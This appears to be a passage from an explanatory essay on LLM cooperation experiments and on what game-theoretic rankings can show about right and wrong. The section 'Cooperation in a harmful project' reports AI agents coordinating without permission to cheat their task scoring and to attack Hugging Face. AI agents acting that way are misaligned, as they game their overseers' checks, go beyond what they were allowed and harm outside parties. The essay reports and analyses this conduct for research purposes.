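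The cooperation rate is a questionable measure of morality in the contract setting. An agent that kept its contract until the other side broke it would score only a little over 50%, because half of its opponents always defect, yet many people would think it had behaved fairly. The same defence doesn't work in the privacy setting, because a rival's misconduct doesn't excuse harming innocent users.

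### Rules that make cooperation pay

In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues instead told each agent to maximise its own points, then tested which rules would lead such agents to cooperate. The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without.

The agents played four games. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with the soldiers' payoffs, the second was a public goods game for three players, and the third was a trust game in which both players choose at the same time. In the fourth, the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both receive that price. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Both would receive 5 if they both named 5, but each gains by undercutting the other until both name 2.

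Tewolde and colleagues combined each game with several mechanisms. In the soldiers' dilemma, these work as follows:

- Repetition: the same two agents play again with probability 0.8 after each round. If one defection ends cooperation for good, steady cooperation is worth 10 points on average and defecting at once is worth 7.
- Reputation: agents change partners every round but see their new partner's recent record. In a second version they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
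- Mediation: agents can let a mediator choose for them. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both agents delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. Against an agent that delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Delegating is never worse than acting alone, whatever the other agent does.
- Contract: agents agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector must pay 2 to the cooperator, cooperating earns 2 whatever the other does, and defecting earns 1.

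The agents had to propose and vote on the mediators and contracts themselves. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support full cooperation among selfish agents if repeated interactions are likely enough to continue and reputations include the longer records. They also point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium. The theory therefore doesn't predict which mechanism will work best in practice.

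The table gives average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that universal defection scores 0 and universal cooperation scores 1. The last column shows the result after 1,000 steps of simulated selection by payoff.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
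| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Since the instructions asked for points, this shows that the models understood the games, but it gives little evidence about whether they are selfish by default. The high scores after selection come from a population that has lost most of its weaker players, such as GPT-4o, which often failed to use the mediator even when delegating was clearly best.

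Reputation worked poorly because the models misused it, so a good record brought an agent little benefit. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, and they defected against recent defectors at least 80% of the time.

Contracts produced the highest average payoff, but the models did not benefit equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

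*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts in a longer game. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left. Players can promise to pay for each other's later steps, but these promises are not binding. GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards.

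Without contracts, players failed to pay for 32% of the promised steps that came due. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B, though some players had run out of chips. On average, pairs earned 77% of the maximum joint score without contracts and 89% when they could negotiate a contract that a program enforced.

The wording of a contract mattered as well as its enforcement. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a programmed contract, and 46% with a contract in ordinary language, which another model interpreted during play. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but players with ordinary-language contracts made fewer further trades, often because they thought the contract already covered what they needed.

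On boards where only one player could finish alone, contracts raised the dependent player's score by 68% but did not significantly raise the stronger player's. In Nash's and Gauthier's theories, the stronger player would insist on a gain before signing. The models often agreed to cover equal numbers of squares instead, which may reflect a sense of fairness or a failure to recognize their own advantage. When contracts on these boards transferred points instead of chips, 39% gave points to only one player, so the tendency toward equal terms did not carry over.

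### Unfamiliar partners

Wyse and colleagues' agents only met copies of themselves, which makes cooperation easier to achieve by accident. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2024 contest that tested agents with unfamiliar partners and situations in Concordia, a text-based simulator. Twenty-five teams wrote code that controlled memory and planning for agents built on a small model, Gemma 2 9B. The teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final scores came from 14 new ones, which included haggling over fruit, organising a strike and forming an alliance between villages.

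In some scenarios, most of the players were copies of the submitted agent, which tested whether its cooperation could withstand a few uncooperative newcomers. In others, a single copy joined a group with different habits, which tested whether it could fit in.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational" agent that the organisers used for comparison. Agents did worse in scenarios that required persuasion or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams reported much higher scores during practice, which suggests that they had adapted their agents to the public scenarios. Since every team used the same small model, the results are better evidence of how hard it is to transfer cooperation to new settings than of what current models can do.

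In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) mixed more recent models in a game based on climate negotiations. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability. An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round.

A single unreliable partner could make a group that gave exactly enough miss the target. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached it. When one copy of Qwen3-235B replaced a Gemini player, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round. Groups of Grok 4.20 could still succeed with such a partner because they gave far more than necessary. All-Grok groups had the same perfect success rate as all-Gemini groups, but each player kept only 5 units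 on average, compared with 20 for Gemini.

The lowest contributor in a group always does at least as well as the others, since everyone faces the same catastrophe. Huynh and colleagues simulated selection within a single group of six, and selection therefore favoured Qwen, which gave less than its partners. At a 90% risk, groups of the selected models reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, selection instead favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

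### Habit, recognition or calculation

An agent may cooperate because it is following a moral principle, repeating a habit from training, reproducing what textbooks say about a game it recognises, or calculating that cooperation will increase its payoff. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by changing the game's description, payoffs or partners and checking which explanation fits the agent's response.

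Huynh and colleagues' game is a clear test of whether models contribute out of habit. If the probability of a catastrophe is zero, a contribution costs the giver and benefits nobody, so neither self-interest nor concern for others can justify it. At 10%, players keep an average of 36 units each if the group gives nothing and 20 if it meets the target. At 90%, giving nothing leaves them an average of only 4. The table gives average contributions when all six players were copies of the same model. In the last three columns, the prompt stated that only the player's own cash mattered.

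| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

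With the original prompt, four of the five models paid to prevent a catastrophe that could not happen. Habit is the most natural explanation. The original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target and called the game a social dilemma, but removing this wording changed little, so the models were not simply reacting to it. Stating the goal had a much larger effect on three of the four. With the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and the full share at high risk, as an agent that calculated its expected payoff would.

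When asked, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy paid more at each risk level, yet under the original prompt they gave about the same amount at low and high risk. This could be consistent with strong risk aversion, but a strongly risk-averse player would still give nothing when there was no risk.

The models responded to their partners, but seldom in the way that would have earned them the most. Claude and Gemini stopped giving once further contributions could make no difference, but Qwen and Grok often continued, possibly because they had lost track of the total, which the prompt did not show. Of 1,000 games with partners that followed fixed rules, the models played only 186 perfectly, and in all 186 the best strategy was to give an equal share, which most of the models did anyway.

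*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) provides better evidence of calculation. Each agent has a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only its partner can find out which one, but looking carries a penalty and means giving up a reward of 0.35. In the controlled version, helping leaves the helper better off if its share of the team's reward exceeds 0.35 plus the penalty. With a penalty of 0.10, for example, the share must exceed 45%.

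GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra began to help at almost exactly the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024 respectively. But Opus also helped in 46% of the cases where helping reduced its own payoff, and Fable 5 did so in 98% of them. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in some cases they said they accepted the loss to protect the other agent. This looks more like a moral motive than the contributions at zero risk do, because the help actually benefited another agent and the models knew what they would lose.

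Even so, Fable 5's helpfulness depended on the version of the game, so the motive behind it is hard to describe as a settled principle. In the full game, where its partner was another model rather than a script, it looked for the hidden danger in 56% of cases when looking was free and never when the cost was highest.

A good result for the team doesn't show that anyone helped. When Malenfant used a program to improve the prompt of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of cases in which an agent gave something up to help fell from 51% to 0.3%. The model had learned to avoid the option that looked most valuable, because that option had always been the unsafe one. When this pattern changed, success fell to 12.5% in one test and to zero in another.

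There is less evidence that models recognise textbook games. Tewolde and colleagues' models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because it is the simplest of the four games or because it appears often in training data. Recognising the game could also lead a model to defect, since textbooks teach that defection is the dominant action in a single round. A low cooperation score may therefore result from learned game theory instead of selfishness.

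The reasons that models give also need careful interpretation. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the agents' written reasoning, and found that the agents justified most choices at least partly by self-interest or equilibrium play and almost never expressed concern about inequality. This suggests that they were calculating their own payoffs, but the prompt had asked them to earn points. GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated without a mechanism, sometimes recognised the dominant action and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable", so its cooperation rate was partly a by-product of bad strategy.

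In MoralSim, rewording two of the prompts changed the cooperation rates of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by an average of only 1.8 points, so their conduct depended little on the exact phrasing. The game, moral setting, opponent and survival risk together explained 87% of the variation in DeepSeek-R1's conduct but only 26% in Llama 3.3 70B's. Llama cooperated much more often than DeepSeek-R1, but its conduct would be harder to predict.

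### Cooperation in a harmful project

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on separate cybersecurity tasks began to work together without permission. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, about 1,200 agents used a shared message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model, and roughly 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol.

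The agents divided up work, passed on what they learned and built on each other's results. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the group, which would count as contributing everything in a public goods game among the agents. Self-interest may explain much of the other cooperation, since the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how to trick the system that scored their tasks.

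A cooperation score measures only what agents do for the other players, and Hugging Face was not a player. Tewolde and colleagues similarly warn about collusion, where agents help each other at the expense of everyone else. In MoralSim's privacy and pollution settings, the cooperative action also protects outsiders. This partly avoids the problem, but it also means the settings can't show whether an agent cares about the other players or the outsiders. A test could separate the two by using a game in which cooperation helps the agent's partner but harms an outsider.

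## What a best-performing principle shows about right and wrong

Suppose that people playing the hawk-dove game let whoever arrives first keep a prize worth 20. They average 10 each, and nobody gains by breaking the rule. If the taller person always takes the prize instead, the average is still 10. This rule is just as stable, because a shorter person who fights gets −10 instead of 0, and a taller person who backs down gets 10 instead of 20. Although the two rules perform equally well, most people would think the height rule unfair, since the shortest person in the population never gets anything.

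Three claims about a principle are easy to confuse. The claim that it scores best is the result of a calculation and holds only for the games, agents and objective function used. The claim that people would adopt it, or that it would survive selection, is a prediction about behaviour. The claim that it is right means that people ought to follow it, whether or not they do. Slavery was wrong even though it survived for thousands of years, and a principle could be right even if hardly anyone has ever followed it.

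### The missing premise

An argument from a score to a verdict about right and wrong has to look something like this:

1. Of all the candidate principles, *P* gives the highest value of the objective function *W*.
2. The right principle is the one that gives the highest value of *W*.
3. So *P* is the right principle.

Simulations and proofs can support step 1. Larger populations and more realistic games make that step more secure, but they have no bearing on step 2, which is a claim about what matters.

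Defining "right" as "gives the highest value of *W*" doesn't help. Parfit (2004) points out in *What We Could Rationally Will* that if "right" just means "produces the best outcome", then the claim that right acts produce the best outcome is trivial. It would be true by definition, so nobody would learn what to do from it.

A modeller cannot avoid the problem by choosing an objective function that looks neutral, either. Parfit imagines a choice about scarce medical resources. Either Green lives to 25 and a thousand other people live to 80, or Green lives to 26 and the others live to 30. A modeller who maximises the lowest payoff must choose the extra year for Green, which Parfit thinks is plainly wrong. Maximising the average avoids this result, but it also favours payoffs of 12 and 0 over 5 each. People accept or reject such objectives by comparing them with their moral judgements, and they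 have to do this before they can learn anything about what is right from a ranking.

### Judging duties by their results

The problem is most serious for deontology, the view that some acts are duties or are forbidden whatever their results. Studtmann and colleagues rank a version of it by average material payoff. A Kantian can object that this ranking assumes consequentialism. If breaking a promise is wrong even when it pays, then a low score for promise-keepers shows how much payoff they lose by keeping promises and does not count against the duty.

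Studtmann and colleagues anticipate the objection. They claim only that if a principle's share of a mixed population is the criterion of moral correctness, then agents who may choose between selfishness and universalising have a better principle than agents who always universalise. Kant would reject that criterion. They answer that the winning agents still face the conflict between self-interest and the moral law that Kant thought central to autonomy. But on Kant's view, an agent who resolves this conflict in favour of selfishness whenever selfishness has the higher value acts wrongly.

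A better reply is to include the duty in the score. *Parfit's final arguments in normative ethics* (Hooker, 2021) describes a form of consequentialism that Parfit developed late in life, in which some kinds of act are bad in themselves. Suppose that keeping a promise produces a total of 9 and breaking it produces 10. If the breach itself counts as a loss of 2, breaking the promise scores 8, and keeping it is the better act.

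This works for simple cases, but it treats broken promises as something to minimise. If one person could stop two others from breaking their promises by breaking her own, doing so would give the higher score, since one breach lowers the score by 2 and two lower it by 4. Many deontologists think her duty is to keep her own promise. Hooker makes the same point about parents, who may have a duty to help their own children even if other parents then lose the chance to help theirs. A modeller could count only an agent's own breaches, but each agent would then have a different objective function, and there would be no single ranking of principles.

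### Mutual advantage as the point of morality

Contractarians such as Gauthier reply that they can supply the missing premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces their problem to Hobbes, whose "Foole" asks why he should keep an agreement once the other side has done its part. Telling him that it is his duty gives him no reason he recognises, but if a set of rules benefits everyone, everyone has a reason to accept it. For contractarians, this shared reason justifies a moral rule, so showing that rational people would agree to a principle and keep to it is a way of showing that it is right.

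Binmore's reply is more deflationary. In his theory, norms of fairness evolved because they help people settle on one of the many equilibria in the game of life, and there is no higher standard to judge them by. He therefore denies that there is anything more to a norm's rightness than its survival. The drawback is that a critic of a stable but brutal society can express disapproval or propose another equilibrium, but cannot say that the society is getting something wrong.

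Both replies are coherent, but neither follows from a model. The view that morality exists for mutual advantage is itself a claim about what matters, and Parfit gives a reason to doubt it. In practice, requiring everyone's agreement gives more power to people who control more resources and least need morality's protection. Giving each person a veto seems to protect the weak, but people with more resources can refuse with less harm to themselves.

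### Parfit's argument for the best rules

Parfit's own proposal removes the bargaining. Each person imagines having the power to choose which principles everyone will accept, and knows all the relevant facts, including who will gain and who will lose. His argument then runs as follows:

1. People ought to act on the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose.
2. Everyone could rationally choose whatever they have sufficient reason to choose.
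3. Everyone has sufficient reason to choose the principles whose acceptance would make things go best.
4. There are no other principles that everyone has sufficient reason to choose.
5. So people ought to act on the principles whose acceptance would make things go best.

Parfit later called such principles "optimific". He argued from his revision of Kant's formula of universal law to rule consequentialism, so he thought Kantians and consequentialists were climbing the same mountain from different sides.

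The argument depends most on step 3. Someone who would lose from the best principles has a selfish reason to choose different ones. Parfit holds that people also have impartial reasons to care how things go for everyone. According to Hooker, he thought these reasons strong enough to make choosing the best principles rational, because the choice would affect everyone, everywhere, from then on. Anyone who believes that all reasons come from self-interest, or from one's own desires, will reject this step. Parfit admits that his formula fails on those views, because no principles would be rational for everyone to choose.

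The argument therefore links results to rightness, but the results need not be average payoffs. Parfit uses "best" to mean what everyone has most reason to want from an impartial point of view, which may include equality. Suppose two people find 10 units of something that neither has a special claim to. A split of 5 and 5 has the same average as a split of 10 and 0. Parfit argues that only equal shares pass his test, since nobody could rationally choose a principle that gave them less than an equal share. Studtmann and colleagues cite Parfit to explain why it matters which principle does best when everyone follows it, but a principle that maximises average material payoff is optimific in Parfit's sense only if nothing else makes an outcome better.

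Near the end of his last book, in a passage Hooker quotes, Parfit argued more briefly that because what matters most is how well things go, people ought to try to follow optimific rules, the rules that would make things go best. Because Parfit stated the premise openly, it is easy to find and dispute.

### How many people follow the rule

If a principle's results do determine whether it is right, we have to decide how many people to assume will follow it. In Parfit's example, if everyone were a pacifist, nobody would need to defend themselves, but in the actual world a rule against all violence leaves the weak with no defense against the cruel. Podgorski's *Wouldn't it be Nice?* repeats a variant from Parfit: never use violence unless someone else does, and in that case kill as many people as you can. If everyone complies, this rule has exactly the same results as pacifism. A score that assumes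 full compliance therefore doesn't measure how a principle treats people who break it.

In Regan's case, 100 people can produce a benefit worth 110 if at least 60 of them take part, and each person who stays out produces 1. The case shows how the verdict can change with how many people accept a rule. Suppose that everyone who doesn't accept a given rule stays out. The table gives the total value produced.

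| Rule | 100% accept | 90% accept | 50% accept | Average over 1% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take part | 110 | 120 | 50 | 94.6 |
| Stay out | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Take part if at least 59 others will | 110 | 120 | 100 | 112.3 |

Brad Hooker assesses rules by what would happen if about 90% of people in each new generation internalised them, and he includes the burden of teaching them. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, defend this figure as a compromise, high enough for the rules to count as those of a whole society but low enough to reveal the problems caused by people who reject them. Between the two simple rules, this test favours taking part.

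Michael Ridge thinks any single level of acceptance is arbitrary, and that rules suited to a society where 90% of people accept them may be wrong for one where 60% do. Trying to convert others to good moral rules might be overzealous in the first society and a necessary evil in the second. He would choose the rules with the best average results across all levels of acceptance, and here that approach favours staying out.

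Hooker and Fletcher reply that a rule to do good for others, up to some limit of self-sacrifice, already requires people to spread good rules when doing so would help enough. They also show that averaging a code's value across levels of acceptance can mislead. With three levels, one code might be worth 100 at each, while another is worth 323 if everyone accepts it and −10 at the other two. The second code has the higher average, 101, but is worse at two of the three levels.

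The conditional rule in the table does at least as well as both simple rules at every level. But people who follow it have to know how many others will take part, and rules with many such conditions are hard to teach. Ridge accepts that the best code might make only rough distinctions, such as between a society where most people accept it and one where hardly anyone does. *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions* observes that, at the extreme, it is hard to call a code ideal if nobody would accept it.

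### Rules judged by distant worlds

Podgorski argues that changing the level of acceptance doesn't remove the underlying fault of deciding what one person should do by looking at worlds that person cannot bring about. Suppose that only 30 of Regan's 100 people will take part, whatever any one of them does. If the benefit rises from 110 to 130, nothing in their world changes, because they never reach 60. But the larger benefit, which nobody can obtain, raises the average for "take part" from 94.6 to 102.8, so Ridge's test now ranks it above "stay out".

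Podgorski's own cases are more extreme. In one, a device produces enormous good if exactly 90% of people follow a rule to do a jumping jack every noon, and a second device destroys the universe if anyone does one at noon while the share following the rule is not 90%. Under Hooker's test, people should do the jumping jack even where few others follow the rule. Adding an exception for disasters doesn't help if the first device works only when people accept a rule without exceptions. And a theory that lets the results in the actual circumstances override everything else becomes act consequentialism, because it recommends whatever act has the best results.

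The same objection applies to Kant's test, if that test depends on what would happen in a world where everyone acted on a maxim. It would also apply to using the economists' version of universalising as a standard of right action.

*Solving the ideal worlds problem* defends the idea behind these theories with a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A sheriff can save five people from a lynch mob by framing one person for a murder. If nobody will find out, framing them has better results than refusing. Yet people benefit greatly from courts they can trust, and no single sheriff can create or destroy that trust. A theory that counts the value of the whole pattern of behavior can explain why framing is wrong.

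The proposed repair is to count only actual goods in favour of a rule. For example, the good that fair trials do supports rules that make fair trials right. On this approach, a benefit that Regan's group never produces would seem not to support a rule to take part. This looks like an improvement, though it gives less guidance about practices that do not exist yet.

### Choosing between the two winners

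Studtmann and colleagues suggest that the principle that performed best under full compliance, utilitarianism combined with universalising, would suit a society of angels, or ideal parties drawing up a social contract. People who think moral rules should allow for real imperfections might prefer the principle that performed best among selfish agents, selfishness combined with universalising.

Their payoffs give a more complicated answer. If 90% of a population follow a principle and the rest are selfish, everyone's average payoff is 0.427 with utilitarianism and universalising, and 0.393 with selfishness and universalising. The full-compliance winner stays ahead of its rival at every other level of acceptance too, so both Hooker's and Ridge's tests would favour it if teaching costs were equal. (Universalising alone does better than either when fewer than about 16% accept it. No principle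 is therefore best at every level, which is what Podgorski takes Parfit's later version of rule consequentialism to require.)

These comparisons hold the level of acceptance fixed. If people switch to selfishness whenever that raises their own payoff, the full-compliance winner settles at a stable share of about 37% and its rival at about 60%. The average payoff across everyone is then 0.359 with the full-compliance winner and 0.374 with the rival. A consequentialist should therefore prefer the rival only if education, law and social pressure cannot keep people from drifting towards selfishness. Whether they can is largely an empirical question, and the simulation includes none of these institutions. These payoffs would give a deontologist no reason to accept either principle.

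### Stable norms can be bad

Some writers think a moral principle must at least be able to survive. This is a weak test if people meet repeatedly or can punish each other, because almost any norm can then be stable. Game theorists have proved, in a family of results known as the folk theorem, that many patterns of behaviour can be equilibria when a game continues indefinitely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a strategy from the economist Robert Sugden, in which people cooperate with innocent partners and defect against guilty ones. A person becomes guilty by defecting against someone innocent. In the soldiers' dilemma, this can give selfish people a reason to be honest. But suppose people also become guilty by dealing honestly with a member of an outcast group. After each round there is a 90% chance of another, with a partner from outside that group. An honest deal with an outcast yields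 2 now and 1 in each later round, an expected total of 11. Refusing yields 1 now and 2 in each later round, an expected total of 19, so selfish people will keep up the boycott even if none of them has anything against the outcasts.

Real norms can persist for similar reasons. Families may continue footbinding or female genital cutting because each wrongly believes that the others are committed to it. Game theory suggests that, to end such a practice, families may have to reveal publicly and at the same time that they would rather stop. But game theory doesn't establish that these practices are bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, researchers who study bad norms have mostly taken their badness as obvious and tried to explain why they persist.

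Studtmann and colleagues argue that a principle which cannot coexist with selfish agents suits only conditions far removed from human life. This argument has some force for lawmakers, who need rules that people will keep, but less for someone deciding how to act. The opponents of slavery were right even when they were few, and they changed the laws and penalties that had kept slavery stable. A principle that dies out in a model without punishment might likewise survive in one with punishment, so its failure shows that it needs support rather than that it is mistaken.

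### Those outside the game

A model's total includes only the payoffs written into the model. Suppose that four villages can each gain 10 by dumping waste in a river, and that each village's waste will do 15 worth of harm to people downstream a century later. Dumping adds 40 to the total if the model includes only the villagers, but subtracts 20 if it also includes the people harmed later. Analyzing the four-village game would not reveal the omission. Climate change has this structure, since the worst harm from today's emissions may fall on future generations.

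Animals and future people cannot be players in the game, because they cannot make offers, return favours or retaliate. A modeller who ranks principles by an objective function can still include them by adding their welfare to *W*. Gauthier accepted their exclusion, and contractarians have no equally simple way to avoid it unless the players happen to care about those left out.

Including them also raises questions that we cannot answer with mathematics. The modeller must decide how much a pig's pain counts compared with a person's. If a principle affects how many people will exist, "maximise welfare" is ambiguous, because it could mean average or total welfare. Ten people with a welfare of 10 each have a higher average than 20 people with 8 each, but a lower total (100 instead of 160). Most games have a fixed number of players, so this ambiguity does not arise.

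Parfit's view allows more protection for animals. He thinks that everyone has reasons to prevent or relieve the pain of any conscious being. People choosing principles for the whole world would therefore have reason to choose ones that protect animals, even though animals would have no part in the choice. This protection again comes from a claim about reasons rather than from the structure of the game.

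### Acting for moral reasons

Another objection is that the agents in these models never act morally, whatever they do. Christine Korsgaard holds that human action is distinctive because people can ask whether what moves them is a good reason, and govern themselves by the answer. Thomas Nagel argues that if ethics is an inquiry with its own standards of justification, a biological explanation of moral beliefs will tell us much less about ethics. Similarly, a theory of how humans evolved the ability to count would not settle a question in mathematics.

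In *Ethics, Morality, and Game Theory*, Alfano reports Robert Solomon's view that the "rational" agent of game theory is a monster, and that someone who calculates self-interest before doing the right thing has had one thought too many.

Solomon's charge is partly unfair. A payoff function can describe a pattern of choices without describing anyone's thoughts, so it can represent a soldier who keeps his promises without hesitation. But for the same reason it may not show why he keeps them.

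Studtmann and colleagues reply to Korsgaard and Nagel that the agents in their model choose between principles, and that the agents that do best against selfishness are among those that can choose. But these agents adopt whichever principle has the highest moral payoff on the modeller's scale and cannot ask whether that scale is good, so they lack self-government in Korsgaard's sense. The reply leaves Nagel's objection largely unanswered, because his objection concerns how anyone could justify a moral belief, not what the agents can choose.

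Parfit (2017) follows Kant in allowing that an act can lack moral worth without being contrary to duty. A model that leaves out motives may therefore help to show which acts are wrong, even if it cannot distinguish a good person from a prudent one.

### What the models can contribute

One legitimate use of formal models is to find assumptions that a verbal argument leaves hidden. Parfit's criticism of Rawls is an example. Harsanyi gave people behind the veil of ignorance an equal chance of being anyone, whereas Rawls denied them any knowledge of the probabilities and argued that they would then protect the worst-off. Both versions are equally impartial, since neither lets anyone favour themselves. Parfit concludes that the veil gives Rawls no argument against utilitarianism. If Rawls rejects equal chances because they lead to utilitarian results, he has used his conclusion to choose his premises.

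Models can also test claims about consequences, which most moral theories need at some point. The economist Thomas Schelling studied the effects of wanting a few neighbours like oneself by letting simulated people of two types move around a grid. In a version in the Stanford Encyclopedia, little changes if people want at least 20% of their neighbours to be of their own type. At 30%, the neighbourhoods become markedly segregated, although everyone would accept being outnumbered by more than two to one. This shows that a preference this mild, which might seem harmless, can have large effects, but it doesn't prove that the preference is wrong.

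Finally, a model can show that a theory is self-defeating, meaning that people who follow it do worse by the theory's own standard. Parfit thought that if everyone tried to do whatever was impartially best, things would go worse, partly because they would care equally about everybody and have no strong love for anyone. An act consequentialist can again reply that the theory is a standard for judging acts, not a way to make decisions.

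Ordinary morality has a similar problem because it requires parents to put their own children first. Suppose that each of two parents can either give 1 to their own child or give 2 to the other's. Whatever the other parent does, each does better for their own child by giving to that child. If both do so, each child gets 1, but if both help the other's child, each gets 2. This is the same dilemma the soldiers face, although the parents are not selfish. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that people could better achieve some of ordinary morality's aims by asking what they can do together. A defender of ordinary morality could reply that parents have a duty to care for their own children themselves, even if the children end up with less. But then the defender can no longer say that parents should put their own children first because this is best for the children.
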